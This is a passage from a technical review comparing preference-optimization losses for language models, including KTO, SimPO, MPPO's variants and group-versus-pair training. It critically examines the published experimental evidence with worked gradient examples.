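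*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) reports that PRO does much worse without this scaling if nothing else limits how far training lowers the scores of rejected responses. Song and colleagues likewise found that performance dropped sharply only when they removed both the scaling and the likelihood term. The later steps of the ranking seem to matter less. When they kept only the first step for rankings of three responses, the average reward fell from 58.7 to 58.1 on one dataset and from 68.0 to 67.8 on another.

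InfoNCA, which Gupta and colleagues use as a baseline, converts the scores into target shares and trains the policy until its own shares match them. In the example, a moderate setting, which divides the scores by 2 before converting them, gives targets of 55% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 5% for D. The push on each response is its target minus its current share, so A is pushed up by 0.281, while B, C and D are pushed down by 0.161, 0.018 and 0.102.

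InfoNCA therefore leaves C almost unchanged, which seems right for a response with a score of 7. The Plackett-Luce choice would keep lowering C as long as C had any chance of winning. The disadvantage of InfoNCA is that the size of the scores has to be meaningful, not just their order. Gupta and colleagues object that reward models often don't give scores that reliable.

### Groups of different sizes

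Queries may have different numbers of rejected responses, for example because tied responses were removed or because a program marked three answers wrong for one query and seven for another. Some losses then give more weight to queries with more rejected responses. This effect is easiest to see at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero.

With averaged pairs or the margin, the push on the winner is then 1/2 for any number of rejected responses. With the Plackett-Luce choice, each of the *N* + 1 responses has an equal chance of winning, so the push on the winner is

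$$1-\frac{1}{N+1}=\frac{N}{N+1}$$

Gupta and colleagues derive a general formula for their set-level loss, and it gives the same result when there is one chosen response.

| Rejected responses | Averaged pairs or margin | Plackett-Luce choice | Pairs added up, not averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 7.5 |

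The Plackett-Luce choice limits the imbalance, since even a very large group counts less than twice as much as a pair. Adding up the pairs without averaging has no such limit. The full-ranking loss pushes on the winner as much as the Plackett-Luce choice does, but its push on the last response keeps growing with group size, from 0.5 in a pair to 1.08 in a group of four and 2.38 in a group of sixteen.

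A developer can remove the imbalance by replacing the sum over the rejected responses with their average:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_+-\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}e^{\hat r_j}\Big)$$

The push on the winner then starts at 1/2 for every group size, and the hard negatives still get the largest share.

It is reasonable to give more weight to queries with more responses, because picking the best of sixteen provides more information than picking the better of two. Fifteen times the weight is too much, though, because the fifteen comparisons all involve the same winner. If every query has four responses, as in UltraFeedback, all queries get the same weight either way.

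### Losses without pairs

All of these losses need at least two responses to the same query. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, introduced in *KTO* (2024), needs only a label that says whether a single response is desirable or undesirable. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The loss for one response, which *SLIME* (2026) gives in an equivalent form, is

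$$\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\hat r-z_0)\big)\ \text{if desirable},\qquad \lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(z_0-\hat r)\big)\ \text{if undesirable}$$

The reference point *z*<sub>0</sub> takes the place of the other response in DPO. It estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model, and it is shared between queries. The constants λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> set the weights of desirable and undesirable responses. If there are three undesirable responses for every desirable one, a developer could make λ<sub>D</sub> three times as large as λ<sub>U</sub>.

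The method can work with very uneven data. One experiment in *KTO* discarded 90% of the desirable responses, leaving ten undesirable responses for every desirable one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the remaining data could still match or outperform one trained with DPO.

KTO gives up the comparison between responses to the same query. Suppose A is labelled desirable and the others undesirable, with *z*<sub>0</sub> at 0 and both constants at 1. The push is 0.247 up for A and 0.235, 0.250 and 0.240 down for B, C and D. B gets the smallest push, although it is the one the policy overrates, because the push is largest for rewards close to *z*<sub>0</sub> and shrinks in both directions. A response whose reward is far out of line with its label therefore has little effect, which is useful only if the label is wrong.

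The developer also has to choose the minimum score for a "desirable" response. If that score is 7, B and C become desirable too, and the data no longer records that A is better than B. The same threshold has to work for every query, easy or hard. DPO avoids this problem because β log *Z*(*x*), the part of the reward that depends only on the query, cancels between two responses. With a single response it doesn't cancel, and a shared reference point can't correct for differences between queries.

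Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, present a Google DeepMind method that can learn even if all the labels are good or all are bad. It maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The first term raises the probability of good responses, the second lowers the probability of bad ones, and the third keeps the policy close to the reference model. When α is 1 and β is 0, the loss is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the good responses.

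The third term is essential when every labelled response is bad. Without it, the policy could increase the objective forever by lowering the probability of the bad responses, and nothing would determine what it should write instead. Suppose the reference model can write only A, B, C and D, each with a probability of 25%, and only D is labelled bad. With α at 0 and β at 4, the best policy never writes D and writes each of the others a third of the time, which keeps their original proportions. If β is smaller, the objective has no maximum, and if it is larger, D keeps some of its probability.

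The right value of β depends on the share of bad responses. If two of the four were bad, β would be 2. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use one value for all queries, so developers have to tune it and set it high enough. Their derivation also assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, but in sparse data, other models usually wrote them. The third term then gives less protection, because it mainly preserves the probability of text that the reference model would write.

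This method also lacks DPO's weighting, which reduces the push on a pair once the policy ranks it correctly. The push on a bad response stays the same no matter how improbable the response becomes, and only the third term counteracts it.

Both methods suit data such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers. They are less suitable for a dataset like UltraFeedback, because converting its scores to good and bad labels would discard comparisons the judge has already made.

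## What is the MPPO method, and how good is the evidence for it?

MPPO (multi pair-wise preference optimization) uses the average probability of a response's tokens as its reward, so training needs no reference model. Its loss compares the best response with all the rejected ones in a single term. Xie and colleagues posted the paper in December 2024 and presented it in 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. Later work by another group gives some support to this choice of reward. The evidence for the single term consists of one score per benchmark, and the mathematics of the loss gives reason to doubt that the term produced those scores.

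### Average token probability as the reward

For a response *y* with |*y*| tokens, the reward is

$$p=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big)^{1/|y|}=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

*p* is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If a four-token response has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.144 and *p* is its fourth root, about 0.62. Without the root, long responses would nearly always have lower rewards than short ones, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1.

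DPO's implicit reward measures how much more probable a response has become since preference training began, whereas *p* measures how probable it is now, so they can rank responses differently. In the four-response example, B has a higher implicit reward than A, but A may still be more probable per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that the rejected response had the higher average log probability in almost half of the pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by implicit reward. They consider this a flaw because a model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model. Xie and colleagues make a similar argument. Removing the reference model also cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% in Meng and colleagues' tests, compared with a standard DPO implementation.

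SimPO, or simple preference optimization, is MPPO's closest relative. Its reward is β log *p*, and its loss asks the chosen response to win by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log p_+-\beta\log p_--\gamma\big)$$

Here *p*<sub>+</sub> belongs to the chosen response and *p*<sub>−</sub> to the rejected one. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with parts of this loss removed one at a time and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 21.5% with the full loss, 16.8% without the margin and 11.9% without the averaging over tokens. MPPO keeps the averaging but drops the logarithm, β and the margin. Xie and colleagues present this as an advantage because only the learning rate is left to tune.

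SimPO also has a theoretical basis that MPPO lacks. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replace the penalty for leaving the reference model in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The reward then equals a constant times log π, plus a term that cancels when two responses are compared, as in DPO. SimPO's averaging and margin are practical additions that do not follow from this derivation. Xie and colleagues do not derive the use of *p* without the logarithm, and argue only that raising *p* makes good responses more likely.

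### How this reward changes a training step

For one chosen and one rejected response, the MPPO loss is −log σ(*p*<sub>+</sub> − *p*<sub>−</sub>). The paper does not work out its gradient, but this takes one line, because the gradient of *p* is *p* times the gradient of log *p*:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\sigma(p_--p_+)\,\big(p_+\nabla\log p_+-p_-\nabla\log p_-\big)$$

SimPO pushes the chosen response's average log probability up and the rejected one's down with equal force. MPPO also multiplies each push by the response's own *p*, so a response with a *p* of 0.2 gets a third of the push it would get with a *p* of 0.6, other things being equal. In sparse data, this mostly affects text written by other models, which tends to have a lower probability under the policy than the policy's own text. If GPT-4 wrote the chosen response, with a *p* of 0.3, and a model similar to the policy wrote the rejected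 one, with a *p* of 0.6, the push is 0.17 up for the chosen response and 0.34 down for the rejected one, so the policy learns more about avoiding the familiar response than about producing the better one.

In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) regard the same scaling as a benefit. Their loss is *p*<sub>−</sub> − *p*<sub>+</sub>, which is close to MPPO's loss for a single pair. They point out that chosen and rejected responses often share tokens, so a strong push down on the rejected one can lower the probability of the chosen one too. With *p* as the reward, the push on a rejected response fades as the response becomes improbable. In their training runs, the probability of chosen responses fell less than with SimPO. Their explanation is partly overstated. They say that a logarithmic reward makes the push on a very improbable response enormous, because its gradient divides by the probability.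 But the gradient of the probability shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio stays moderate.

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) deliberately uses *p* to give less weight to text unlike the policy's own. It multiplies the DPO loss of each pair by the *p* of both responses. Because this weight applies to the whole pair, the pushes up and down stay balanced, unlike in MPPO. Zhou and colleagues also found that *p* can be low even for the policy's own responses, when the policy spreads its probability over many possible answers to a query, and they adjust the weights to compensate. MPPO has no such adjustment, so a query with one predictable answer counts for more than an open-ended one, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the responses.

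The scaling also doesn't properly correct for the fact that other models wrote the data. A proper weight is the policy's probability of a response divided by the probability under the model that supplied it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that weighting by the policy's probability alone is a valid correction only if the starting policy gave every response the same probability.

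The reward therefore also has a very narrow range. Even if the chosen response had a *p* of 1 and the rejected one a *p* of 0, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the chosen response only a 73% chance of winning. The weight σ(*p*<sub>−</sub> − *p*<sub>+</sub>) always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so unlike DPO's, it can't fall close to zero once the policy ranks a pair correctly.

### Eight ways to use four responses

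Xie and colleagues built eight losses on this reward. Two are pointwise, meaning they treat each response separately. They divide the judge's score by 10 and train *p* to match the result, using cross-entropy (Point-CE) or squared error (Point-MSE). The printed Point-MSE formula has a minus sign, presumably a misprint, that would drive *p* away from the score.

The problem with this approach is that it can make even bad responses more likely. In the four-response example, suppose *p* is currently 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.3 for D, the worst response. The targets are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, so training raises the probability of all four, including D. In Xie and colleagues' training logs for the cross-entropy version, every response became more likely, and the gap between the best response and the others shrank.

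The other six losses compare responses. In the formulas below, *N* is the number of rejected responses, and responses 1 to 4 are ordered from best to worst.

| Variant | Loss |
|---|---|
| Pair-Single | $-\log\sigma(p_+-p_j)$ for one rejected response, picked at random |
| Pair-MNS | $-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma(p_+-p_j)$ |
| Pair-MNM | $-\log\sigma\big(Np_+-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\big)$ |
| Pair-MCS | $-\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(p_i-p_j)$ over all pairs |
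| Pair-MCM | $-\log\sigma\big(\sum_{i<j}(p_i-p_j)\big)$ over all pairs |
| List-MLE | negative log of the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking |

MNS keeps the comparisons separate and adds up their losses. MNM, the version Xie and colleagues recommend, merges them by adding up the differences inside the sigmoid. MCS and MCM do the same for every pair, including pairs of losing responses. List-MLE is the full-ranking loss with *p* as the reward.

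The merged loss is less new than it looks. Since *Np*<sub>+</sub> minus the sum of the rejected rewards equals *N* times the difference between *p*<sub>+</sub> and their average,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MNM}}=-\log\sigma\big(N(p_+-\bar p)\big),\qquad \bar p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j$$

This is the margin loss that compares the chosen response with the average rejected one, except that the difference is multiplied by *N*, the number of rejected responses. This factor acts like the β that MPPO claims not to need. With three rejected responses, it raises the chosen response's highest possible probability of winning from 73% to 95%.

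For MCM, the sum over pairs simplifies too. The best of four responses wins three comparisons, the next wins two and loses one, and so on, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MCM}}=-\log\sigma(3p_1+p_2-p_3-3p_4)$$

The second-best response has a positive sign, so training promotes it. This doesn't fit Xie and colleagues' description of MCM as suppressing lower-scoring responses more strongly and higher-scoring ones less. If the tie between B and C in the example produces no comparison, B and C each win once and lose once, so they drop out and the loss depends only on A and D.

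The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the average log probability of the four responses up (positive) or down (negative), at the values of *p* above and with B placed ahead of C. The Pair-Single numbers are averages over the random choice of the rejected response.

| Variant | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-Single | +0.27 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Pair-MNS | +0.81 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
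| Pair-MNM | +0.64 | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Pair-MCS | +0.81 | +0.23 | −0.18 | −0.41 |
| Pair-MCM | +0.48 | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| List-MLE | +0.43 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.30 |

The first three losses push in almost the same proportions, and so do MCS and MCM.

### The experiment

Xie and colleagues started from a Llama-3-8B model that Meng and colleagues had fine-tuned on UltraChat, a dataset of chat conversations, and released. They trained it with each loss on UltraFeedback, using all four responses and GPT-4's scores. For comparison, they report results for DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. Like MPPO, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) works without a reference model and uses the same geometric mean.

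The evaluation used two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo rates the answers from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard has 500 technical queries. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of wins.

| Method | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 23.4 | 5.97 |
| Pair-MNM | 21.6 | 6.16 |
| Pair-Single | 19.1 | 5.96 |
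| DPO | 15.9 | 5.93 |
| Pair-MCS | 14.6 | 5.72 |
| Point-MSE | 13.1 | 4.43 |
| KTO | 12.8 | 5.87 |
| Point-CE | 12.8 | 4.38 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 5.49 |
| Pair-MCM | 7.8 | 5.77 |
| List-MLE | 5.4 | 5.87 |
| Pair-MNS | 5.1 | 5.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.3 | 4.62 |

MNM scores highest on MT-Bench and second to SimPO on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues conclude from this that using several responses is better than using one pair, that the loss should merge the rejected responses, and that singling out one best response is enough.

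The table gives weak support for using several responses. Seven of the eight MPPO variants train on all four responses, and six of those seven score lower than Pair-Single on both benchmarks. Only MNM scores higher, by 0.20 points on MT-Bench and 2.5 percentage points on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues picked MNM using the same benchmarks on which they report its performance. The best of eight scores is likely to be partly due to luck, so MNM's lead would probably be smaller on a new test.

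Each method has only one reported score, with no measure of spread, but other work suggests how large the spread might be. Zhou and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds. In the setting closest to this one, a base model trained on UltraFeedback, the standard deviations on MT-Bench were 0.04 for DPO and 0.10 for their own method. In another setting, the standard deviation for DPO was 0.41. A lead of 0.20 between two single runs could therefore be real or due to chance. Meng and colleagues similarly warn that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and that small differences on it may be random. For Arena-Hard, if the two sets of results are treated as independent, the limited number of queries alone produces a standard error of roughly 2.5 points for the difference between MNM and Pair-Single, which is as large as the difference itself.

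### Does merging explain the Arena-Hard gap?

On Arena-Hard, MNM wins 21.6% of the comparisons and MNS wins 5.1%. This gap is much too large to come from the choice of queries, so the two trained models must really differ, but this doesn't mean that the difference between their losses caused the gap.

For *p* values of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the gradients of the two losses with respect to *p* are as follows, with the signs reversed so that positive numbers raise a reward:

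$$\text{MNS: }(1.35,\,-0.48,\,-0.45,\,-0.43)\qquad\text{MNM: }(1.06,\,-0.35,\,-0.35,\,-0.35)$$

The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.9997, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. The MNS gradient is about 27% longer. With three rejected responses, the cosine can't fall below 0.98 for any values of *p*, because the sigmoid changes little over the range of possible differences.

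Merging does change how much weight different queries get. If the chosen response's *p* is 0.2 below that of every rejected response, MNM pushes it up by 1.94, and if it is 0.2 above, by 1.06. MNS pushes it up by 1.65 and 1.35 in the same two cases. MNM therefore gives relatively more weight than MNS does to queries that the policy gets wrong, which might well help. But a developer could get the same effect with a single pair by multiplying its difference by 3, and Xie and colleagues did not test this.

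Pair-Single makes the result even harder to explain. It picks one of the three rejected responses at random, so over many queries its average gradient is exactly one third of the MNS gradient. The two losses therefore push the model in the same direction on average, with different step sizes and amounts of noise. Yet Pair-Single scores 19.1 on Arena-Hard and MNS scores 5.1. A learning rate that works for one could be too high for the other, although Adam, the optimizer in Meng and colleagues' experiments, cancels most of a constant factor in the gradient. Xie and colleagues adjusted the learning rate but don't report the values or whether they searched separately for each variant.

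Moving from MCS to its merged version, MCM, also leaves the direction of the gradient almost unchanged, but this time the Arena-Hard score falls from 14.6 to 7.8. Xie and colleagues say MCM does poorly because it promotes responses other than the best one. But MCS promotes the second-best response in the same proportion and scores almost twice as high.

The training logs don't settle the matter. Xie and colleagues call the curves for MNS and MNM fundamentally similar, with the average likelihood about 0.05 higher under MNM. They take this as a sign of a better decision boundary, but the pointwise losses also raised the likelihood, so the increase alone doesn't show that. Response length may also have affected the scores. Arena-Hard has no penalty for length, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it favors long answers, but Xie and colleagues report no lengths. Longer answers might also explain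 why the pointwise models do worse than the starting model on MT-Bench but win about four times as often on Arena-Hard. Most likely, something other than the formulas, such as the learning rate, the length of the answers or one bad run, moved these scores by ten points or more. If so, we can conclude little about merging from MNM's lead of 2.5 points over Pair-Single.

### The comparison with DPO and SimPO

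Three of the Arena-Hard baseline scores are identical to those Meng and colleagues had already published for the same type of model: 3.3 for supervised fine-tuning, 15.9 for DPO and 23.4 for SimPO. Yet the two papers name different versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the November 2023 preview and the April 2024 version, and two judges would be very unlikely to give three models exactly the same scores. Xie and colleagues may have copied the figures, in which case MNM's lead of 5.7 points over DPO may partly reflect a change of judge. Or they may have used the same judge and named it wrongly. The MT-Bench scores for these models do differ between the papers, so that comparison is probably fair, but MNM leads DPO by only 0.23 points and SimPO by 0.19 on that benchmark.

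These scores are of historical interest only. Even in 2024, Meng and colleagues' tests gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the base model, 22.3 on Arena-Hard without further training, slightly more than MNM scored. A Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters reached 59.1 after SimPO training.

### Other tests of the reward

The reward has better support than the merged loss, mainly from Xiao and colleagues, who tested the loss *p*<sub>−</sub> − *p*<sub>+</sub>. MPPO's single-pair loss behaves much like half of that loss, because its weight stays close to one half for most pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, their loss beat SimPO for all four Llama and Mistral models, by 0.9 to 5.7 percentage points in length-adjusted win rate. One of these models was a Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, as in the MPPO experiment.

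| Llama-3-8B base | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 7.7 | 38.7 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 7.7 | 31.5 |
| *p*<sub>−</sub> − *p*<sub>+</sub> | 25.2 | 7.7 | 51.0 |

The largest gain is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because the probability of chosen responses, which are often the correct solutions, falls less during training. When they added a reference model, the GSM8K score dropped to 45.2, which supports training without one. They also report one figure per method, and their AlpacaEval 2 baselines match those of Meng and colleagues. They used only one rejected response per query, so their results don't show whether to merge several.

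Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, found evidence against a linear reward. They test a family of rewards that contains both methods:

$$r_\alpha=\beta\,\frac{1-p^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As α approaches 0, this becomes SimPO's β log *p*. At α = −1 it becomes β(*p* − 1), which for β = 1 is MPPO's reward minus a constant that cancels when responses are compared. The push on a response's average log probability is proportional to *p*<sup>−α</sup>, so improbable responses get less push when α is negative and more when it is positive. For example, a response with a *p* of 0.2 gets about 30% more push than one with a *p* of 0.6 at α = 0.25, but 67% less at α = −1.

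On AlpacaEval 2, slightly positive values of α gave the best results, and performance fell faster on the negative side. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the tuned version raised the length-adjusted win rate from SimPO's 42.1% to 45.4%. This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, who got better results with a linear reward than with a logarithmic one. Part of the reason may be that Gupta, Tang and colleagues kept β and the margin from SimPO. If those settings stayed fixed while α varied, they may have suited a linear reward badly, because differences in *p* are much smaller than differences in log *p*. Their experiments also used responses generated by the policy, so they don't show how the scaling affects text from other models, which matters most for sparse data.

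Training without a reference model may be less safe when the policy learns from its own new responses. Çağatan and Akgün trained models of three sizes to summarize text, replacing the usual reference-model penalty with the entropy bonus from their derivation of SimPO. The 2.8-billion-parameter model exploited the reward model's errors at every setting and never improved on its starting point, while training with a reference model remained stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. They suspect SimPO works on fixed datasets because the data and the margin limit how far the policy drifts. MPPO has no margin, and Xie and colleagues tested it only on a fixed dataset.

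### Different numbers of rejected responses

The title of the MPPO paper describes a method for "arbitrary negative samples", but the experiments do not vary their number. Every query in UltraFeedback has four scored responses, so *N* is 3 in every merged run. Xie and colleagues did not add or remove responses for any query, or leave any unscored. They ran the experiment with only one base model and one dataset.

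The factor *N* in the merged loss changes the relative weight of queries with different numbers of responses. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes up the chosen response's *p* when that *p* is 0.2 above or below the average *p* of the rejected responses.

| Rejected responses | Chosen 0.2 above average | Chosen 0.2 below average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 5.62 |
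| 15 | 0.71 | 14.29 |

A query with fifteen rejected responses counts 26 times as much as one with a single rejected response if the policy ranks the responses wrongly, but less than twice as much if it ranks them correctly. One large group with a wrong label could therefore dominate a batch. Replacing *N* with a fixed constant would avoid this, but the constant would need tuning. Whether more responses per query help at all is a separate question. Answering it requires varying their number while keeping the rest of the training fixed, as a 2026 comparison did.

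## Do more responses per query improve the trained model?

Training on more responses per query usually helps a little. In the most thorough comparison so far, by Leng and colleagues, training on groups of responses raised the average score of the two larger models by 1 to 3.5 points over training on random pairs, and by at most 1.5 points over training on pairs of the best and worst responses. The experiments also show that group training can ruin a model unless the loss also keeps the probability of the chosen responses from falling.

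### The experiment

Leng and colleagues took a 4B Gemma 3 model and two Olmo models, 7B and 32B, all of which had been through supervised fine-tuning, and trained them on the dense dataset described earlier. They used eight chosen and eight rejected responses per query for the two smaller models and four of each for the 32B model. The training losses did not use the reward model's scores, so they included no information about which chosen responses were better than others.

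The team compared DPO with four group losses: averaged pairs, the margin loss, the Plackett-Luce choice and the set-level loss of Gupta and colleagues. For DPO, they picked one chosen and one rejected response at random. Every loss included a likelihood term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen responses. The losses divided log probabilities by response length, so β had to be much larger than the usual 0.1. The team tried values from 2 to 15 on the smaller models.

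The table shows the average over 15 benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The 4B model's average leaves out two contests that were too hard for it.

| Training | 4B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after supervised fine-tuning | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Imitating the chosen responses only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
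| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| Plackett-Luce choice | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| Set-level loss | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| Averaged pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

All four group losses beat random pairs on the 7B and 32B models, but none does on the 4B model. Most of the gain is in mathematics. On the six mathematics benchmarks, the 32B model's average rises from 52.8 with random pairs to between 57.7 and 59.8 with the group losses. On the other nine benchmarks, its average is 59.0 with random pairs and between 57.3 and 59.5 with the group losses, three of which score below DPO. The 7B model gains 4.6 to 6.1 points in mathematics and at most 2 points elsewhere.

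The team's choice of checkpoints may add to this pattern. They tested each model on mathematics every 100 steps, then reported either the checkpoint with the best mathematics score or the last one, whichever did better. They applied this rule to every method, but it favors methods whose mathematics scores reach a high peak during training. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about a point between the group losses mean little.

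In a separate experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated eight responses to each mathematics query during training, and a program checked the answers. The numbers of right and wrong responses therefore varied by query. Training with DPO gave an average score of 45.7 on the six mathematics benchmarks, and training with the group losses gave averages of 46.6 to 47.6.

### A better pair closes most of the gap

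Training on a random pair is a weak baseline for judging the group losses. Eight chosen and eight rejected responses form 64 possible pairs, and a random one may compare the worst chosen response with the best rejected one. Pairing the best response with the worst gives a clearer contrast and requires no extra resources. On the 7B model, the group losses beat random pairs by 2.4 to 3.5 points but beat best-worst pairs by only 0.4 to 1.5. On the 32B model, compared with best-worst pairs, the margin loss is 0.9 points behind, the Plackett-Luce choice ties, and averaged pairs lead by 1.2.

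Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks but say that their conclusion holds. This is fair for averaged pairs, which beat the best-against-worst pair on all three models, though by only 0.1 points on the smallest. However, the appendix reports best-against-worst results for only one value of β, while the group losses were tried with four values on the 4B and 7B models. Some of the remaining lead could come from this extra tuning.

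The comparison also doesn't control for compute. Every run took 1,139 steps of 128 queries, so each step processed 256 responses at two per query and 2,048 at sixteen. The single-pair runs didn't get eight times as many steps or queries to make up the difference. More steps might have helped the random pairs, whose best 7B checkpoint came near the end of training, at step 1,100, but probably not the best-against-worst pairs, whose mathematics score peaked at step 500 and then fell. The experiment is therefore a good guide for developers who already have sixteen scored responses and want to know whether to use them all, but it doesn't show that groups are the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

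### How many responses are enough?

Leng and colleagues also varied the group size (the total number of chosen and rejected responses) for the 7B model, keeping β fixed for each loss. With one chosen and one rejected response, all four losses are identical to DPO, so the first column below shows DPO with random pairs at the same β.

| Loss | β | 2 responses | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
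| Averaged pairs | 2 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Plackett-Luce choice | 2 | 48.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 50.9 |
| Set-level loss | 5 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Margin | 15 | 43.3 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |

Increasing the number of responses per query from two to four adds 2 to 3 points. Going from eight to sixteen adds at most 1.4, and the Plackett-Luce choice gets worse. The margin loss seems to need large groups, but this may be because it uses a β of 15, which was the best value for groups of sixteen. Even ordinary DPO does badly at that β.

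The gain from using four responses instead of two matters most for sparse data, and it may be smaller than it looks. The general procedure takes the top *k* and bottom *k* responses. If the groups of four were chosen this way, they contained the two best and two worst of the sixteen responses, and should be compared with the pair containing only the best and worst, which scored 50.5 at a β of 2. In that case, going from two responses to four adds only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

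Other experiments with small groups of responses also found little benefit from adding more. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), the starting model wrote all the responses, and the reward model that labelled them also judged the results, so the trained models were tested on the same reward they were trained on. For an 8-billion-parameter model, going from two responses to four changed the win rate over the starting model from 69.1% to 70.2% with one loss and from 63.3% to 60.1% with another. A 70-billion-parameter model showed no consistent gain either. The paper concludes that the number of responses makes no significant difference in this setup.

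*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best of two, three or five responses. On AlpacaEval 2, the plain win rate rose from 48.7% with two responses to 51.2% with five, but each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. The length-adjusted win rate and the Arena-Hard score barely changed. *HPS* (2025) tested much larger groups, of 5 to 100 responses, and found that the policy's output quality stayed flat. With the paper's own loss, the gap between the rewards of good and bad responses kept growing, so the policy learned to separate good training responses from bad ones without writing better responses itself.

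Some studies report gains, usually with diminishing returns. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) found this pattern with longer lists of candidate responses, and Liu and colleagues got most of their improvement on school mathematics by going from two responses to four. A larger pool can also help a method that trains on only one pair per query, because there are more pairs to choose from. In *DCRM* (2025), choosing the pair from eight responses rather than five raised a Llama 2 model's length-adjusted win rate from 22.4% to 23.4%. The paper suggests that the gains may shrink because all the responses come from one model and resemble each other. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) varied the pool from 2 to 16 responses, with a fixed budget of judgements, and also found diminishing gains.

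Groups may have a clearer advantage when the important mistakes are in the middle of the ranking. *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of machine translations that read well but omit or invent part of the content. These rank between the best and worst translations, so a best-against-worst pair rarely contains one. The paper's method therefore trains on the full list of candidates. Averages over general benchmarks would not show such a benefit.

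Group size matters for a different reason when the policy writes its own responses and a program marks them right or wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) studies GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rates each response relative to the rest of its group. A group that is all right or all wrong therefore gives no training signal, which was the case for 44% of groups of eight in the logged data that the paper analyses. By the paper's formula, about 10 responses are enough if the policy gets half its answers right, but a query with a 5% success rate needs about 70. Yet Wu (2025), in *It Takes Two*, reports that GRPO with two responses per query performed as well as with sixteen, using one eighth of the responses and less than a third of the training time.

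### Why averaging over pairs reduces noise

Leng and colleagues give a mathematical reason why averaged pairs should work better than random ones. Suppose A is the chosen response in the four-response example, and each training step compares it with one of the others at random. A third of the steps compare A with B, and in those steps the loss pushes B down by 0.574. The other steps don't push B. Averaged pairs push B down by 0.191 at every step. The total over many steps is the same, but with random pairs the push varies from step to step.

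In general, let *g*<sub>pair</sub> be the gradient from one random pair, *g*<sub>all</sub> the average gradient over all the pairs for that query, and μ the average over the whole dataset. For any given query, the expected value of *g*<sub>pair</sub> is *g*<sub>all</sub>, so the noise splits into two parts:

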